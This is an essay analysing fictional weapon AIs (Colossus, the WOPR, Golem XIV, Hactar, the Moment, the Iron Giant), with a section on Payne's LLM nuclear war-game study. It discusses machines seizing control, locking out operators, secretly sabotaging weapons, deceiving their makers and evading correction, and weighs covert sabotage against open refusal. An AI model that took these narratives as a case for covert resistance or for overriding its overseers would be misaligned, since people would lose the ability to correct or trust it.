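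A more careful instruction might have helped, but it couldn't have forbidden Colossus to threaten mass killing, because a nuclear deterrent works by making that threat. TCM's *The Forbin Project* quotes the choice that Colossus offers humanity, "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". Colossus now gives its makers much the same choice that they built it to give the Soviet Union.

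The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computer as developing ambitions of its own. There is some evidence for this. Colossus promises to deal with famine, overpopulation and disease, which could be ways of removing the causes of war, but it also tells Forbin that people will come to love it. If it only wanted to prevent war, people's fear would be enough. Still, Colossus never questions the purpose it was built for. Some other fictional military computers lose interest in war altogether, while Colossus interprets its original task more and more broadly. It has enormous freedom in how it carries out that task, but shows little sign of choosing its own goals.

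In their last conversation, Colossus tries to win over Forbin, reversing the usual scene in which a human tries to persuade the weapon. Colossus argues that freedom is an illusion and that people are better off under its rule than under one another's. The second claim isn't absurd, given how close the human governments had come to destroying each other. But Colossus sits behind a radioactive moat, so people can't remove it as they sometimes can a human ruler. In the film, Forbin says he will never love it. The novel ends less firmly, with "Never?" According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, Jones's third book leaves Colossus as humanity's guardian only until people have learned to guard themselves, which is a more generous view of its rule than the first book suggests.

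### WarGames: a war that might be a game

*WarGames* opens with two officers in a missile silo who receive an order to launch. One of them can't bring himself to turn his key. The order was a drill, and more than a fifth of the officers tested failed in the same way. The Air Force therefore removes the officers from the silos and connects the missiles to the WOPR, a computer that constantly simulates possible nuclear wars. The film later influenced American policy on computer security.

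David Lightman, a teenager, accidentally dials into the computer while looking for unreleased video games. He gets in with the password "Joshua", the name of designer Stephen Falken's dead son. Falken gave the program the same name. It offers David a game of chess, but he chooses Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side.

The computer puts the simulated attack on the screens at NORAD, the headquarters of North American air defence, where the officers take it for a real one. David hangs up, but the computer keeps playing. When he later asks whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is. The reply is sincere, because the computer has only ever handled war as data. It is meant to win, and it follows the same procedure whether or not there are people in the cities.

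David finds Falken living in seclusion. We Are the Mutants' *Falken's Maze* (2016) describes him as horrified by how his work is used but resigned to it. Falken tells David he never managed to teach Joshua futility, the knowledge that there is a time to give up. He eventually comes to NORAD and persuades the general to wait instead of retaliating. The bases that should have been destroyed report that they are still there, and everyone relaxes.

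The computer still intends to win. It locks the staff out and starts trying combinations of characters to find the code that will launch the missiles. The staff can't shut it down, because the silos would respond to the loss of contact as if NORAD had been destroyed, and launch.

### What noughts and crosses teaches

When the computer has nearly found the launch code, Falken and David get it to play noughts and crosses against itself. According to IMDb's summary, game after game ends in a draw, and the computer begins to grasp futility. It finds the launch code, but before using it, it runs through every nuclear war it has devised, each ending with the message "WINNER: NONE". It then gives up control of the missiles. Shmoop's *The only winning move is not to play* quotes it as saying, "A strange game. The only winning move is not to play." The computer then asks, "How about a nice game of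 chess?"

A player can win noughts and crosses only if the opponent makes a mistake, so two players who make no mistakes always draw. Counting every order in which the players can make their moves, there are 255,168 possible games, and only 46,080 of them are draws. The computer in WarGames plays both sides and soon makes no mistakes on either. It learns that no strategy beats a competent opponent, and it applies that lesson to the war scenarios.

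This isn't quite enough to lead the computer to its conclusion. If it scores a win as 1 and every other outcome as 0, every nuclear war scores 0, but so does staying at peace, and it has no reason to choose peace. To prefer peace, it has to give mutual destruction a lower score, such as −1. Noughts and crosses can't teach it that, because a drawn game does no harm. Perhaps it already counted losses, as a program for planning nuclear wars presumably would. The film doesn't explain, and most viewers supply the missing step without noticing, because they already know that a nuclear war with no winner is much worse than a drawn game.

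### Would it have launched if it could win?

The computer in WarGames would probably have launched the missiles if one scenario had shown an American first strike destroying every Soviet missile on the ground. It had been searching for the launch code in order to win, and it would then have had both the code and a way to win. At the end it doesn't mention the deaths of millions of Russians, and nothing it says suggests that they would have stopped it.

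The main evidence on the other side is that the computer in *WarGames* has the launch code and doesn't use it at once. It first checks whether anybody wins, which is a kind of restraint. But it seems not to know that a launch would differ from another simulation, and a machine that doesn't know there are victims can't be sparing them. Its offer of chess fits this reading, because it still wants to play a game that it might win.

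The WOPR refuses because war is futile. If it had refused out of conscience, it would still have refused after finding a winning strategy. In the *Kalevala*, Ilmarinen's sword objects to killing his wife even though she could hardly have defended herself, and its objection would apply equally to any other easy victim. The WOPR's objection depends on the state of the two arsenals, so better missile defences or a more accurate first strike could remove it.

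An advantage of futility as a reason for peace is that it works on people who don't care about the victims. Two enemies who agree on nothing else can both run the scenarios and see that neither would win. Conscience protects enemies less when only one of them has it, because the other may exploit that.

Colossus had already reached the WOPR's conclusion, calling war "wasteful and pointless" in the broadcast announcing that it will rule the world. Both machines pursue the aim their makers gave them, but Colossus kills thousands of people while trying to keep the peace, and the WOPR kills nobody while trying to win a war. The WOPR treated the war as a game, so it could decline to play. Colossus had to stop everyone from fighting, a task that would never end and that required it to interfere in people's lives.

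### Payne's nuclear crisis simulations

*WarGames* offers the hope that a machine able to think through a nuclear war will decide against it. Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, reports a related experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

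On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it meant to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a side reached the nuclear options, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push its action one to three steps higher, and only that side would know it was an accident.

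Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that the models played 21 games, and at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of them. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95 per cent figure for nuclear signals and threats, which are milder than use. According to Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side used a tactical weapon in the same share of games.

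All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike in one and a set of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and accidents escalated both choices to all-out war.

The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most conciliatory action they took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. Colossus forces people to obey with nuclear threats, but when a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

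Payne's results are weak evidence against the ending of *WarGames* because the game had different rules from the WOPR's. Each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, and a side that gained enough of it won outright. The game treated the result as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Payne reports a winner in every game, so the models never faced the long run of "WINNER: NONE" that changed the WOPR's mind. The experiment therefore doesn't show much about whether they would recognise a futile war. It comes closer to showing what a machine might do if one of the WOPR's scenarios had a winner.

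GPT-5.2 is the most interesting case because it seemed at first to have scruples. In games without a deadline it usually held back, its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne suspects that its restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers and reward harmless ones, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI, which made the model. The restraint gave way when holding back would have meant losing the whole game, but even then GPT-5.2 tried to keep its strikes on military targets.

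The briefings also pushed the models towards escalation. The models read in one that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they feared for their reputations. The rules and briefings are a simpler explanation for at least part of this absence, because a player who conceded would usually lose ground and had just read that losing ground would be a disaster.

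But the briefings didn't fully determine how the games went. In one game where it was warned of an imminent attack, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent", which is close to Falken's advice to the general. Claude later escalated and won.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story. He expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they have. No human players took the same roles, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have been more careful under the same rules.

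*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a reply from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that such abstract scenarios give limited insight into how real crises escalate. It prefers detailed ones, such as a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. On this view, AI matters to nuclear strategy mainly because it changes how people think about escalation, and people will still make the launch decision.

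Payne partly agrees. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told the news site Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but he pointed out that militaries already use these models to advise human strategists. *WarGames* shows a similar danger. Before the computer tries to launch a missile itself, it puts a false attack on the generals' screens and nearly gets them to order a real one.

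## Golem XIV, Hactar and the Moment: weapons that judge their makers

The WOPR in *WarGames* stops trying to launch its missiles because it can't find a way to win, which is still a strategic reason. The computers in "Golem XIV" lose interest in strategy altogether. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published the first part in 1973 and a fuller version in 1981. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, he presents it as a book from 2047 containing two lectures by a computer, with a scientist's foreword, a retired general's introduction, rules for visitors and an afterword. Most of the plot is in the texts around the lectures.

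Golem XIV openly refuses to do its job. Hactar, a computer in Douglas Adams's *Life, the Universe and Everything* (1982), pretends to do his job but hides a flaw in the weapon. The Moment, a weapon in a 2013 episode of *Doctor Who*, leaves the decision to its user but makes him look at what he is about to do.

### What $276 billion bought

Irving Creve, the scientist who writes the foreword, describes an arms race that has moved from missiles to thinking machines. In the 1980s General Eagleton proposes a single computer that would weigh economic, military, political and social data and keep the United States supreme on Earth and beyond the Moon. Congress approves, and a new government board receives $19 billion in its first year, 1986.

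After 2000 the engineers stop designing each computer. They let a national network breed new ones at night, when few people are using it, and it produces sixty-five generations in barely ten years. Creve compares the old computers to insects, which obey their instincts, and the new ones to people, who have to learn how to behave and can therefore change. The board wants the new machines' intelligence without their independence. Its experts build in obedience to the President and loyalty to the national interest as a drive like the human sexual urge, which nobody can abolish by deciding to. They avoid teaching ethics as people learn it, for fear that the machine might reason its way to disloyalty.

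Professor Patch warns that a clever enough computer will cross an "axiological threshold", meaning that it will question every value its makers gave it. If it can't defy an order directly, it will find a way around it. The board ridicules him. The public prefers a best seller that predicts the machine will rule humanity, perhaps in secret alliance with a Russian one, as Colossus does. That prediction depends on a disobedient machine still wanting power. Patch claims only that it might stop wanting what its makers want, and he turns out to be right.

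At first the machines perform well. Golem VI commands the Atlantic Pact's manoeuvres in 2020 and defeats a staff of the best West Point graduates. The Pentagon orders better models anyway, because it believes the Russians are building their own. Soviet scientists deny this and no evidence of such a project appears, which the Americans take as proof that it is secret. The missile in "Dreadnought" reasons the same way about Torres.

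The first refusal comes in 2023, when Golem XII, acting as chief of the general staff during a crisis in Patagonia, refuses to work with General Oliver after evaluating his intelligence. It insults three members of a Senate commission at the inquiry, and after more clashes the authorities dismantle it. The factory rejects the thirteenth Golem as defective. Golem XIV balks the first time it has to help draw up the annual plans for nuclear attack. It tells a meeting of experts that it has no interest in the supremacy of the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it maintains this position when they threaten to dismantle it.

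The board's last hope is a new design called Honest Annie ("Annie" is short for "annihilator"). It completes nine months of education and then stops responding to anyone. The Army has also built a computer, Supermaster, which tells Congress that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones (questions about what exists) and that universal disarmament is the best guarantee of peace. A general tries to attack Supermaster.

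By then the United States has spent $276 billion to build what Creve calls "a set of luminal philosophers", luminal because they compute with light. A court finds that the builders committed no sabotage, and one expert witness explains that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave.

Lem's plot gives this explanation less support than the witness supposes. If great intelligence led every machine to the same values, the three computers should have behaved alike, but Golem XIV lectures, Supermaster recommends disarmament and Annie won't speak. They agree only that military affairs are trivial. A brilliant computer could still have wanted American supremacy without contradicting itself, and might have been very good at achieving it. The way the builders worked explains more. General Fuller writes in the introduction that they knew they couldn't assemble a mind greater than their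 own and had to make an embryo that would go on developing by itself. A machine that repeatedly rebuilds itself has many chances to lose whatever its makers put in at the start.

### Why Golem's refusal is not pacifism

A pacifist thinks that war is wrong and wants other people to stop waging it, but Golem only declines to plan a nuclear attack and makes no effort to prevent one. It doesn't hide the Pentagon's plans, appeal to the public or ask the Soviet Union to disarm. The generals can go back to writing the plans themselves, as they did before computers. The government permanently lends Golem and Annie to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Golem lectures on evolution and the possible forms of intelligence in the universe.

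Richard Popp, who worked with Golem at MIT and writes the afterword, says that it considered violence senseless rather than immoral. To Golem, using force to make humanity fit an ideal order was as crazy as bending a triangle to make it fit a theorem. It called its ethics "calculation", and relied on numbers where people rely on love and pity. In its last lecture it applies to itself St Paul's words about those who "have not love", and adds that it doesn't want any.

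Of the three machines, Supermaster comes closest to pacifism, although its remark about disarmament is also strategic advice. The Army built it to advise on how to keep the country safe, and disarmament may have been its honest answer.

Golem's indifference protects people from a machine takeover, because a machine that doesn't want power has no reason to seize it. In its first lecture, Golem tells its audience that they had secretly looked forward to a titanic struggle with it, and that it won't even defend itself if they smash it. But indifference is a weak safeguard if people annoy the machine. Golem's comparison with triangles explains why it won't use force to improve humanity, but not why an indifferent machine should refrain from using force to be left alone.

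### Honest Annie and the flies

Popp tells the story of the Hussites, whose name comes from "Humanity Salvation Squad". They want to rescue humanity from the two computers and plan to send a truck full of dynamite into the car park under the machines. On the first attempt, the truck's brakes jam. On the second, the radio transmitter meant to steer it breaks down. Then the two people in charge get meningitis, an exploding gas tank burns their replacements, and finally the dynamite goes off during loading and kills four people. Each accident is worse than the one before and happens farther from MIT.

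Popp believes that Annie was responsible. Golem's last lecture has revealed that her thoughts can act directly on matter, and he thinks Golem would have hidden its part better. He compares her to someone who waves flies away from his papers a few times and then gets up and swats them, without wondering why flies land on paper. He admits that his evidence is circumstantial, and amateurs handling dynamite can kill themselves by accident. Annie's makers named her for annihilation, and she refused to work for the military, but if Popp is right, she then killed four people for reasons of her own.

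The Hussites next build an atom bomb. They plan to explode it in the Nevada desert and then claim to have another in a big city, to force the government to destroy Golem and Annie. Their driver is near the Nevada border when he hears on the radio that Golem is dead. At ten past two one night, Golem and Annie had both drawn a burst of extra power and fallen silent for good. Popp thinks they left for some other form of existence and that the plot had little to do with it. He doesn't know what Annie would have done if the government had given in, but he thinks it might have ended in catastrophe.

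Golem speaks for Lem only in part. Lem wrote that he shared many of its views on the accidental origin of human beings, though Golem put them more emphatically, but that he did not share its belief that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant. Hayles (1986), in *Space for Writing*, finds a division in Lem's work between his critical essays, which aim at clear-cut, rational judgements, and his fiction, which he wrote with so little planning that he felt he didn't know what would happen next. "Golem XIV" contains something of both. The lectures are as confident as any essay, but they are presented by Creve, Fuller and Popp, who disagree about the machine and can't say where it went.

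### Hactar's dud bomb

Adams's Hactar works for the Silastic Armourfiends, who fight constantly. They order him to design the Ultimate Weapon, and when he asks what they mean by "ultimate", they tell him to look it up in a dictionary. He designs a very small bomb that, according to Hitchhikers Wiki's *Ultimate Weapon*, would connect the hearts of all the major suns and turn the universe into one gigantic supernova. The Armourfiends try to use it on an enemy's munitions dump, but nothing happens.

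Hactar explains that he deliberately put a small flaw in the bomb because he had worked out that no conceivable consequence of leaving it unexploded could be worse than the known consequence of exploding it, the destruction of everything. He therefore doesn't need to know how likely each consequence is. In *Dark Star*, Doolittle had to make the bomb doubt its order, but Hactar's argument works even if the order is genuine, the people giving it are entitled to do so and all their facts are right.

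Hactar's argument shows that the bomb should not explode, but not that he should have kept the flaw secret. His makers seem not to have realised that the bomb would kill them too, and if he had told them, they might have changed the order. A philosopher might also object, less convincingly, that some futures, such as one in which everybody suffers for ever, would be worse than no future at all. The Armourfiends only wanted to blow up a dump, and nothing they stood to lose by failing was nearly that bad.

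They pulverise him, and later find another way to blow themselves up. But Adams gives Hactar a mind in which every particle carries the pattern of the whole, which makes him imaginative and capable of being shocked. It also means that destroying his body doesn't quite destroy him. His dust drifts through space and, according to Hitchhikers Wiki, forms a dark cloud around the planet Krikkit.

The people of Krikkit have never seen a star because the dust cloud blocks their view, and it doesn't occur to them that anything exists beyond their sky. Hactar influences them very slowly. He arranges for a wrecked spaceship to land on the planet, and within a year they build their own, fly out through the dust and see the rest of the universe. They decide to destroy it. TV Tropes describes them as charming, intelligent people with a strong sense of family who sing beautiful songs and believe in obliterating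 all other life.

They fight an appalling war against the galaxy and lose. Ages later, when they are about to try again, a human traveller called Trillian notices that their behaviour doesn't make sense and works out that someone has been manipulating them. She and Arthur Dent, the hero of the series, go into the cloud, where Hactar admits to it. He regrets failing at the job he was made for and has been trying to make up for it.

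Hactar's visitors break up the cloud, and he seems to accept defeat. But he has slipped Arthur the final version of the bomb, which is about the same colour, weight, size and shape as a cricket ball. Arthur goes to Lord's cricket ground in London with the ball in his bag and can't resist the chance to bowl it to the batsman, who is one of Krikkit's robots. He realises the danger just in time, and the universe survives.

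TV Tropes classes Hactar as an unusually dark example of a character who atones for something. Atonement normally means making up for harm to a victim, but he is atoning for an act that saved everyone, and the makers he disappointed are dead. He never finds a mistake in his argument against the first bomb, which applies just as strongly to the second. He has come to care more about having failed. The weapon in Myers's "The Reluctant Weapon" also returns to its purpose without refuting its scruples, but an insult made it abandon them. Hactar returns to his purpose through his own thinking, which makes him a more worrying case for anyone who hopes that a machine that reasons its way to being good will stay good.

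### The Moment hands over a button

"The Day of the Doctor" marked the fiftieth anniversary of *Doctor Who*. The Doctor is a time traveller from the planet Gallifrey who takes on a new body when he is about to die. Earlier episodes had established that he ended the Time War between his people and the Daleks by destroying both sides. The anniversary episode returns to the day he did it.

In Tardis Wiki's *The Day of the Doctor (TV story)*, Gallifrey's commanders learn that someone has broken into the vaults and taken the Moment, the most feared and forbidden weapon in the universe. Its ancient makers gave it so much power that its operating system became self-aware and, according to legend, developed a conscience. According to TV Tropes' *Eleventh Doctor Era*, nobody dared to activate it for fear that it would judge them. Whereas the Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove* remove the person whose scruples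 might weaken their threat, the Moment adds its own scruples to the user's. Its owners leave it in the vault even while they are losing a war.

The thief is the War Doctor, a version of the Doctor who has fought in the war and no longer feels entitled to the name. He carries the Moment to a barn in the desert and can't find the switch. Its interface appears as Rose Tyler, his companion in a later life, whom he doesn't yet recognise. It asks how many children there are on Gallifrey, and he doesn't know. He says he doesn't expect to survive the explosion, and it replies that surviving will be his punishment. According to Tin Dog (2013), a podcast about the series, the interface challenges him on whether mass killing is his best option and shows him what the choice will do to him.

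The Moment does this by letting him meet two of his future selves. The three end up in a cell in the Tower of London. According to Tardis Wiki, the Moment is invisible to the other two and urges him to ask them how many children died. One says 2.47 billion. The other claims to have forgotten, and his earlier self is furious with him.

This nearly has the wrong effect. The War Doctor sees that the men he will become have saved a great many people, and he suspects that guilt drives them. He concludes that he should use the weapon so that they can exist. The Moment, which had heard him complain that there was never a big red button, gives him one. It has argued against the act as well as it could, and it doesn't pretend to have persuaded him.

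The two later Doctors arrive and offer to press the button with him so that he won't have to do it alone. Their companion Clara is horrified, and the Moment shows them the people of Gallifrey under attack. The Doctors then come up with another plan, and all the Doctor's incarnations work together to freeze the planet and hide it. The Daleks around it destroy each other in the crossfire.

The bomb in the subplot is an ordinary nuclear warhead, so the Doctors have to make people think about those it will kill. Aliens called Zygons have copied the staff of a British military organisation, and its head, Kate Stewart, starts the warhead's countdown because she is willing to destroy London to save the rest of humanity. Her Zygon double is in the room, and neither will back down. The Doctors make everybody present forget whether they are human or Zygon. No one can now favour their own side, so the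 two groups stop the countdown and negotiate. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar test of fairness, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it.

### What changes when the user decides

In most stories of this kind, a person argues with a weapon that decides whether to detonate. In "The Day of the Doctor", the Moment instead argues with the Doctor and leaves the decision to him. Its awareness determines only what he knows when he chooses, so he can't claim afterwards that the machine did it or that he hadn't understood. Herman Kahn objected to doomsday machines because they left no room for a final human decision, whereas the Moment does little except insist that the Doctor make the final decision himself.

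The Moment isn't neutral. It chooses the face the Doctor sees, the questions he has to answer and the parts of his future he visits, and it lets his later selves into a day that time travellers can't normally reach. By controlling what he sees before he decides, it can strongly influence his decision. It also asks him to count only the children of Gallifrey. He stole the weapon because he thought the war would consume everything else too, so a fair count would have included the children on other planets.

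The critic at Reactor had feared that the special would rob the Time War of its meaning, but was won over by the use of Rose as the weapon's conscience. The fear was reasonable, because for eight years the series had presented the Doctor as a man who did something terrible because he had no alternative. The special gives him one, and so leaves open whether he should have pressed the button without it. Clara's first line in Whovian Transcripts (2013) quotes the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius: "Waste no more time arguing about what a good man should be. Be one." But the argument was worth the time in the Doctor's case, since he would not have found the alternative if the switch had been easy to find.

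Sartorial Geek considers the Moment Billie Piper's best character in the series, in which she also played Rose. Jones, in *That awkward 'Moment'*, is more interested in the vault. He reads the episode through Jonathan Schell, an American writer who argued in the 1980s for abolishing nuclear weapons. Jones finds that the series usually takes an apologetic tone when it breaks its long-standing rule against changing history, but much less so with "forbidden weapons", and he takes this as a sign of changing attitudes. The vault supports his point, because the Time Lords have banned the Moment but kept it in working order, and nobody in the episode suggests that they should have taken it apart.

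### Open refusal and covert sabotage

When Golem XIV refuses to serve as a strategist, the Pentagon knows immediately. It can threaten the machine, try to persuade it, order a new one or return to human planners. Refusal withdraws only the machine's own work and leaves every other decision to people, so it is a poor way to prevent a war but does little damage if the machine is wrong.

General Fuller points out that Golem was less open than its admirers suppose. While its makers still thought of it as a tool, it was secretly turning itself into something they could not control. When Congress asked about this, it replied that "Daedalus too declined to inform Minos of certain properties of feather and wax", referring to the wings Daedalus built to escape King Minos in the Greek myth. Creve answers that trying to make Golem a slave of the Pentagon was far worse than deceiving the people who tried.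 That may be true, and it may excuse Golem, but those people may already have lost the power to overrule it by the time they heard its refusal. The evidence on this is mixed, since Golem XII was dismantled, and Golem XIV survived partly because armed guards and some members of Congress protected it.

Hactar's sabotage is more effective than open refusal. If he had refused openly, the Armourfiends would probably have pulverised him sooner and given the job to a computer with fewer scruples. Because they believe they have a working bomb, they don't look for another, and when they try to use it, the flaw saves everyone. But the Armourfiends can't correct a decision they don't know about. If Hactar had been wrong about what the bomb would do, nobody could have told him, and an army relying on it for defence would have discovered the flaw in battle.

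Hactar deceives the people of Krikkit as he deceived the Armourfiends, and in both cases only he knows what is going on. Secrecy lets him save the universe the first time and nearly lets him destroy it the second, though only his opinion of his duty has changed. An outside observer can't tell a machine that sabotages bad orders from one that is waiting to sabotage good ones. Honest Annie is even harder to deal with, because she explains nothing, acts at a distance, makes her own energy and may have killed people who had no proof that she was involved.

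The Moment is the easiest of these machines to overrule. The War Doctor knows that it is judging him, hears its case and still gets the button. The people of Gallifrey and the Daleks can't overrule it, because he stole the weapon and nobody asked them. How well its method works also depends on who picks it up. It kept the Time Lords away for ages because they cared what it would think of them, and it influences the Doctor because he is already ashamed. A Dalek would not mind being judged, and we never learn whether the Moment would have given a Dalek the button too.

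## The Iron Giant and Murderbot: armed robots that decide what they are

In Brad Bird's animated film *The Iron Giant* (1999), a boy makes a weapon think about what it is, much as the Moment makes the Doctor think about what sort of man he will be if he uses it. In 1957 a fifty-foot robot falls from space near Rockwell, Maine. He eats metal, and he nearly dies when he bites into the cables of a power station. Nine-year-old Hogarth Hughes saves him by switching off the current. The Giant doesn't remember who built him or why.

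### A gun with a soul

Warner Bros. had been planning an animated musical with songs by Pete Townshend of The Who, but Bird wanted a different film. In an interview with Desowitz, *Brad Bird Talks 'Iron Giant' 10th Anniversary*, he recalled asking the studio, "What if a gun had a soul and didn't want to be a gun?" When Miller interviewed him ten years earlier for *Lean, Mean Fighting Machine* (1999), he gave only the first half. The second half matters because a gun with a soul might enjoy being a gun, as Myers's repaired weapon does. Bird's robot dislikes the idea of being a gun as soon as he understands it, so the film is about whether he can avoid being one. The Mary Sue, a pop culture website, quotes Bird tracing the pitch to his sister Susan's death from gun violence.

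The film keeps little of *The Iron Man*, the 1968 children's book by the English poet Ted Hughes. In the book, a metal man of unknown origin eats farm machinery in England and makes friends with a boy. He then saves the world from an enormous dragon from space by challenging it to a contest to see who can bear more heat. Bird told Desowitz that the friendship drops out of the book about halfway through. Bird moved the story to Cold War America and added the army, a government agent called Kent Mansley, and Dean McCoppin, a beatnik artist who owns a scrapyard. He also made the robot a weapon. Hughes's Iron Man is dangerous because he is big and hungry. The dragon, which was peaceful until it heard humans at war, is the character who has to give up violence.

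Bird refused to explain where the Giant came from. He told Miller that each answer would lead to more questions, until the film was about "a warrior race of robots". He had planned a dream sequence hinting at a planet full of such machines and a war among them, but it didn't reach cinemas until the extended version in 2015. In the original film, the audience knows as little about the Giant's orders as he does. Unlike the Bolo in "The Last Command", the Giant therefore has no old war to go back to, and nobody needs to convince him that the war is over.

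### Three encounters with guns

In the woods, Hogarth and the Giant find two hunters standing over a deer they have shot. The hunters run away and leave a rifle behind. *20 Years Later, the Message of Iron Giant Is More Urgent* (George, 2019) describes how the Giant's eyes narrow and begin to turn red when he sees the gun. Hogarth doesn't notice because he is busy explaining that guns kill things, but his voice happens to bring the Giant back to himself.

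The Giant is upset about the deer, and that night Hogarth tries to comfort him. Hogarth says that killing is bad but dying isn't, in the dialogue quoted in Dirks's *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*. He adds that the Giant has feelings and thinks about things, "and that means you have a soul". This argument fails if he means an immortal soul, since a creature could think and feel and still die completely. But if Hogarth means that the Giant matters and can tell right from wrong, thinking and feeling are sensible evidence.

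The second gun is a toy that Hogarth points at the Giant during a game. Hogarth has shown the Giant his comics, and the Giant wants to be Superman. He refuses to play Atomo, a wicked robot, so Hogarth plays the villain. When Hogarth points the toy gun, the Giant's eyes turn red and he fires a beam that almost kills the boy. Dean calls the Giant "a big gun that walks" and drives him off, then looks at the toy and realizes what happened. "It was defensive," he says in dialogue reproduced by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market group. "He reacted to the gun!"

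The third encounter is with the army. The Giant runs to Rockwell and catches two boys who are falling from a building, and for a moment the townspeople like him. Then Mansley persuades General Rogard to attack, although the Giant is holding Hogarth. The Giant doesn't fire back. He runs away and discovers that he can fly, but jets bring him down. Hogarth is knocked out, and the Giant thinks the boy is dead. Cannons unfold from all over the Giant's body, and ordinary weapons can't stop him.

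Hogarth wakes up and runs to the Giant, who doesn't seem to recognize him at first and points a cannon at his face. Hogarth repeats what he said about the deer and adds, "You are what you choose to be." Dean had given Hogarth nearly the same advice about unkind children at school. The Giant lowers his weapons.

The speech may not be the only reason the Giant stands down. He armed himself because he thought Hogarth was dead, and now he sees that Hogarth is alive. If Dean had made the same speech over the boy's body, it would probably have failed. But Hogarth reminds the Giant of an opinion the Giant had already formed for himself in the scrapyard, when he insisted on being Superman. Hogarth doesn't give him a binding order or any fact that would make the army less of a threat.

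### Is he free if a toy gun can trigger him?

A reflex follows a trigger without waiting for judgement, whereas a decision can change when the facts change. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the Giant would have responded differently if he had known the gun was harmless. His shot in the scrapyard was a reflex, because he fired despite having good reason to know this. He was in the middle of a game, and his best friend was holding the gun.

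People have reflexes too, such as blinking at a puff of air, and we don't think these make them unfree. But the Giant's reflex could destroy a house, so a closer comparison is a man who has seizures. He can't decide not to have one, but he can decide not to drive, and we hold him responsible for that once he knows about his condition. The first time the Giant fired at Hogarth, he didn't know he would, so he wasn't to blame. From then on he has to keep away from people with guns or find some way to stop himself. Leaving Hogarth is a reasonable start. Running to the middle of town is less wise, although he saves two falling boys there.

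The Giant's control also seems to improve. In Rockwell, soldiers fire real guns at him, which should be a stronger trigger than a toy, but while he is holding Hogarth he only tries to get away. When he does attack, it is because he believes the soldiers have killed his friend, a motive that a reflex wouldn't need. He then stops while they are still there and still armed, though a pure reflex would have kept going. The film doesn't explain how he overrides the reflex, so children may reasonably conclude that a strong wish is enough. It also leaves open how he would react the next time somebody pointed a gun at him.

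The homing missile in *Dr. Strangelove* can steer itself but can't judge whether it should hit anything. The Giant, by contrast, governs himself, in that he has examined what he is for and rejected it, but he can't yet rely on his body to do what he has decided. Fantasy/Animation's *Between Humans and Machine* compares him to an AI that can only be what its programming makes it, and argues that he can't act as a weapon until somebody provokes him. This describes the cannon well but leaves out his refusal to keep using it, which nobody seems to have programmed.

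The Giant puts his guns away after regaining his full strength, which makes his kindness hard to explain as only damage from the crash. George accepts that the fall disrupted the Giant's purpose, but the weapons are working perfectly by the time Hogarth confronts him. In "The Reluctant Weapon", by contrast, Myers's machine has scruples because of a fault and loses them as soon as it is working properly again.

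Hogarth tells the Giant, "You are what you choose to be," which is false if it means that the Giant can choose not to have cannons. Hogarth's other line, that the Giant doesn't have to be a gun, is easier to defend. Somebody else decides what a gun is for, but the Giant can decide for himself whether to kill, even though he will always be able to kill a great many people.

### The missile

Mansley has persuaded General Rogard to prepare a nuclear missile on the submarine *Nautilus*. Dean convinces Rogard that the Giant only fights when somebody threatens him, and Rogard is ready to call off the strike. Mansley grabs the radio and shouts the order to launch, and the crew obeys even though he has no right to give it. Rogard then points out that the missile is aimed at the Giant, who is standing in the same town as they are.

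The Giant says, "I fix." He tells Hogarth, "You stay. I go," and "No following" (IMDb, *The Iron Giant*). Hogarth had used the same words earlier to stop the Giant from walking home with him. The Giant flies towards the missile, remembers Hogarth telling him that he is who he chooses to be, says "Superman" and closes his eyes. The missile explodes high above the Earth, hurting nobody else.

Like the *Voyager* missile that blows itself up among its twins, the Giant uses his own body to stop a weapon, but he wasn't built to explode, and he also had guns. A machine that can defeat an army might have been able to shoot down the rocket from the ground. Perhaps he didn't trust himself to switch the guns on again so soon, or perhaps Bird wanted him to win without them. George thinks the film rejects any good use of guns, even a legal deer hunt, and the ending fits that reading. It also makes the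 moral harder to apply, because if shooting at the rocket would have saved both the town and the Giant, it is hard to see what would have been wrong with it.

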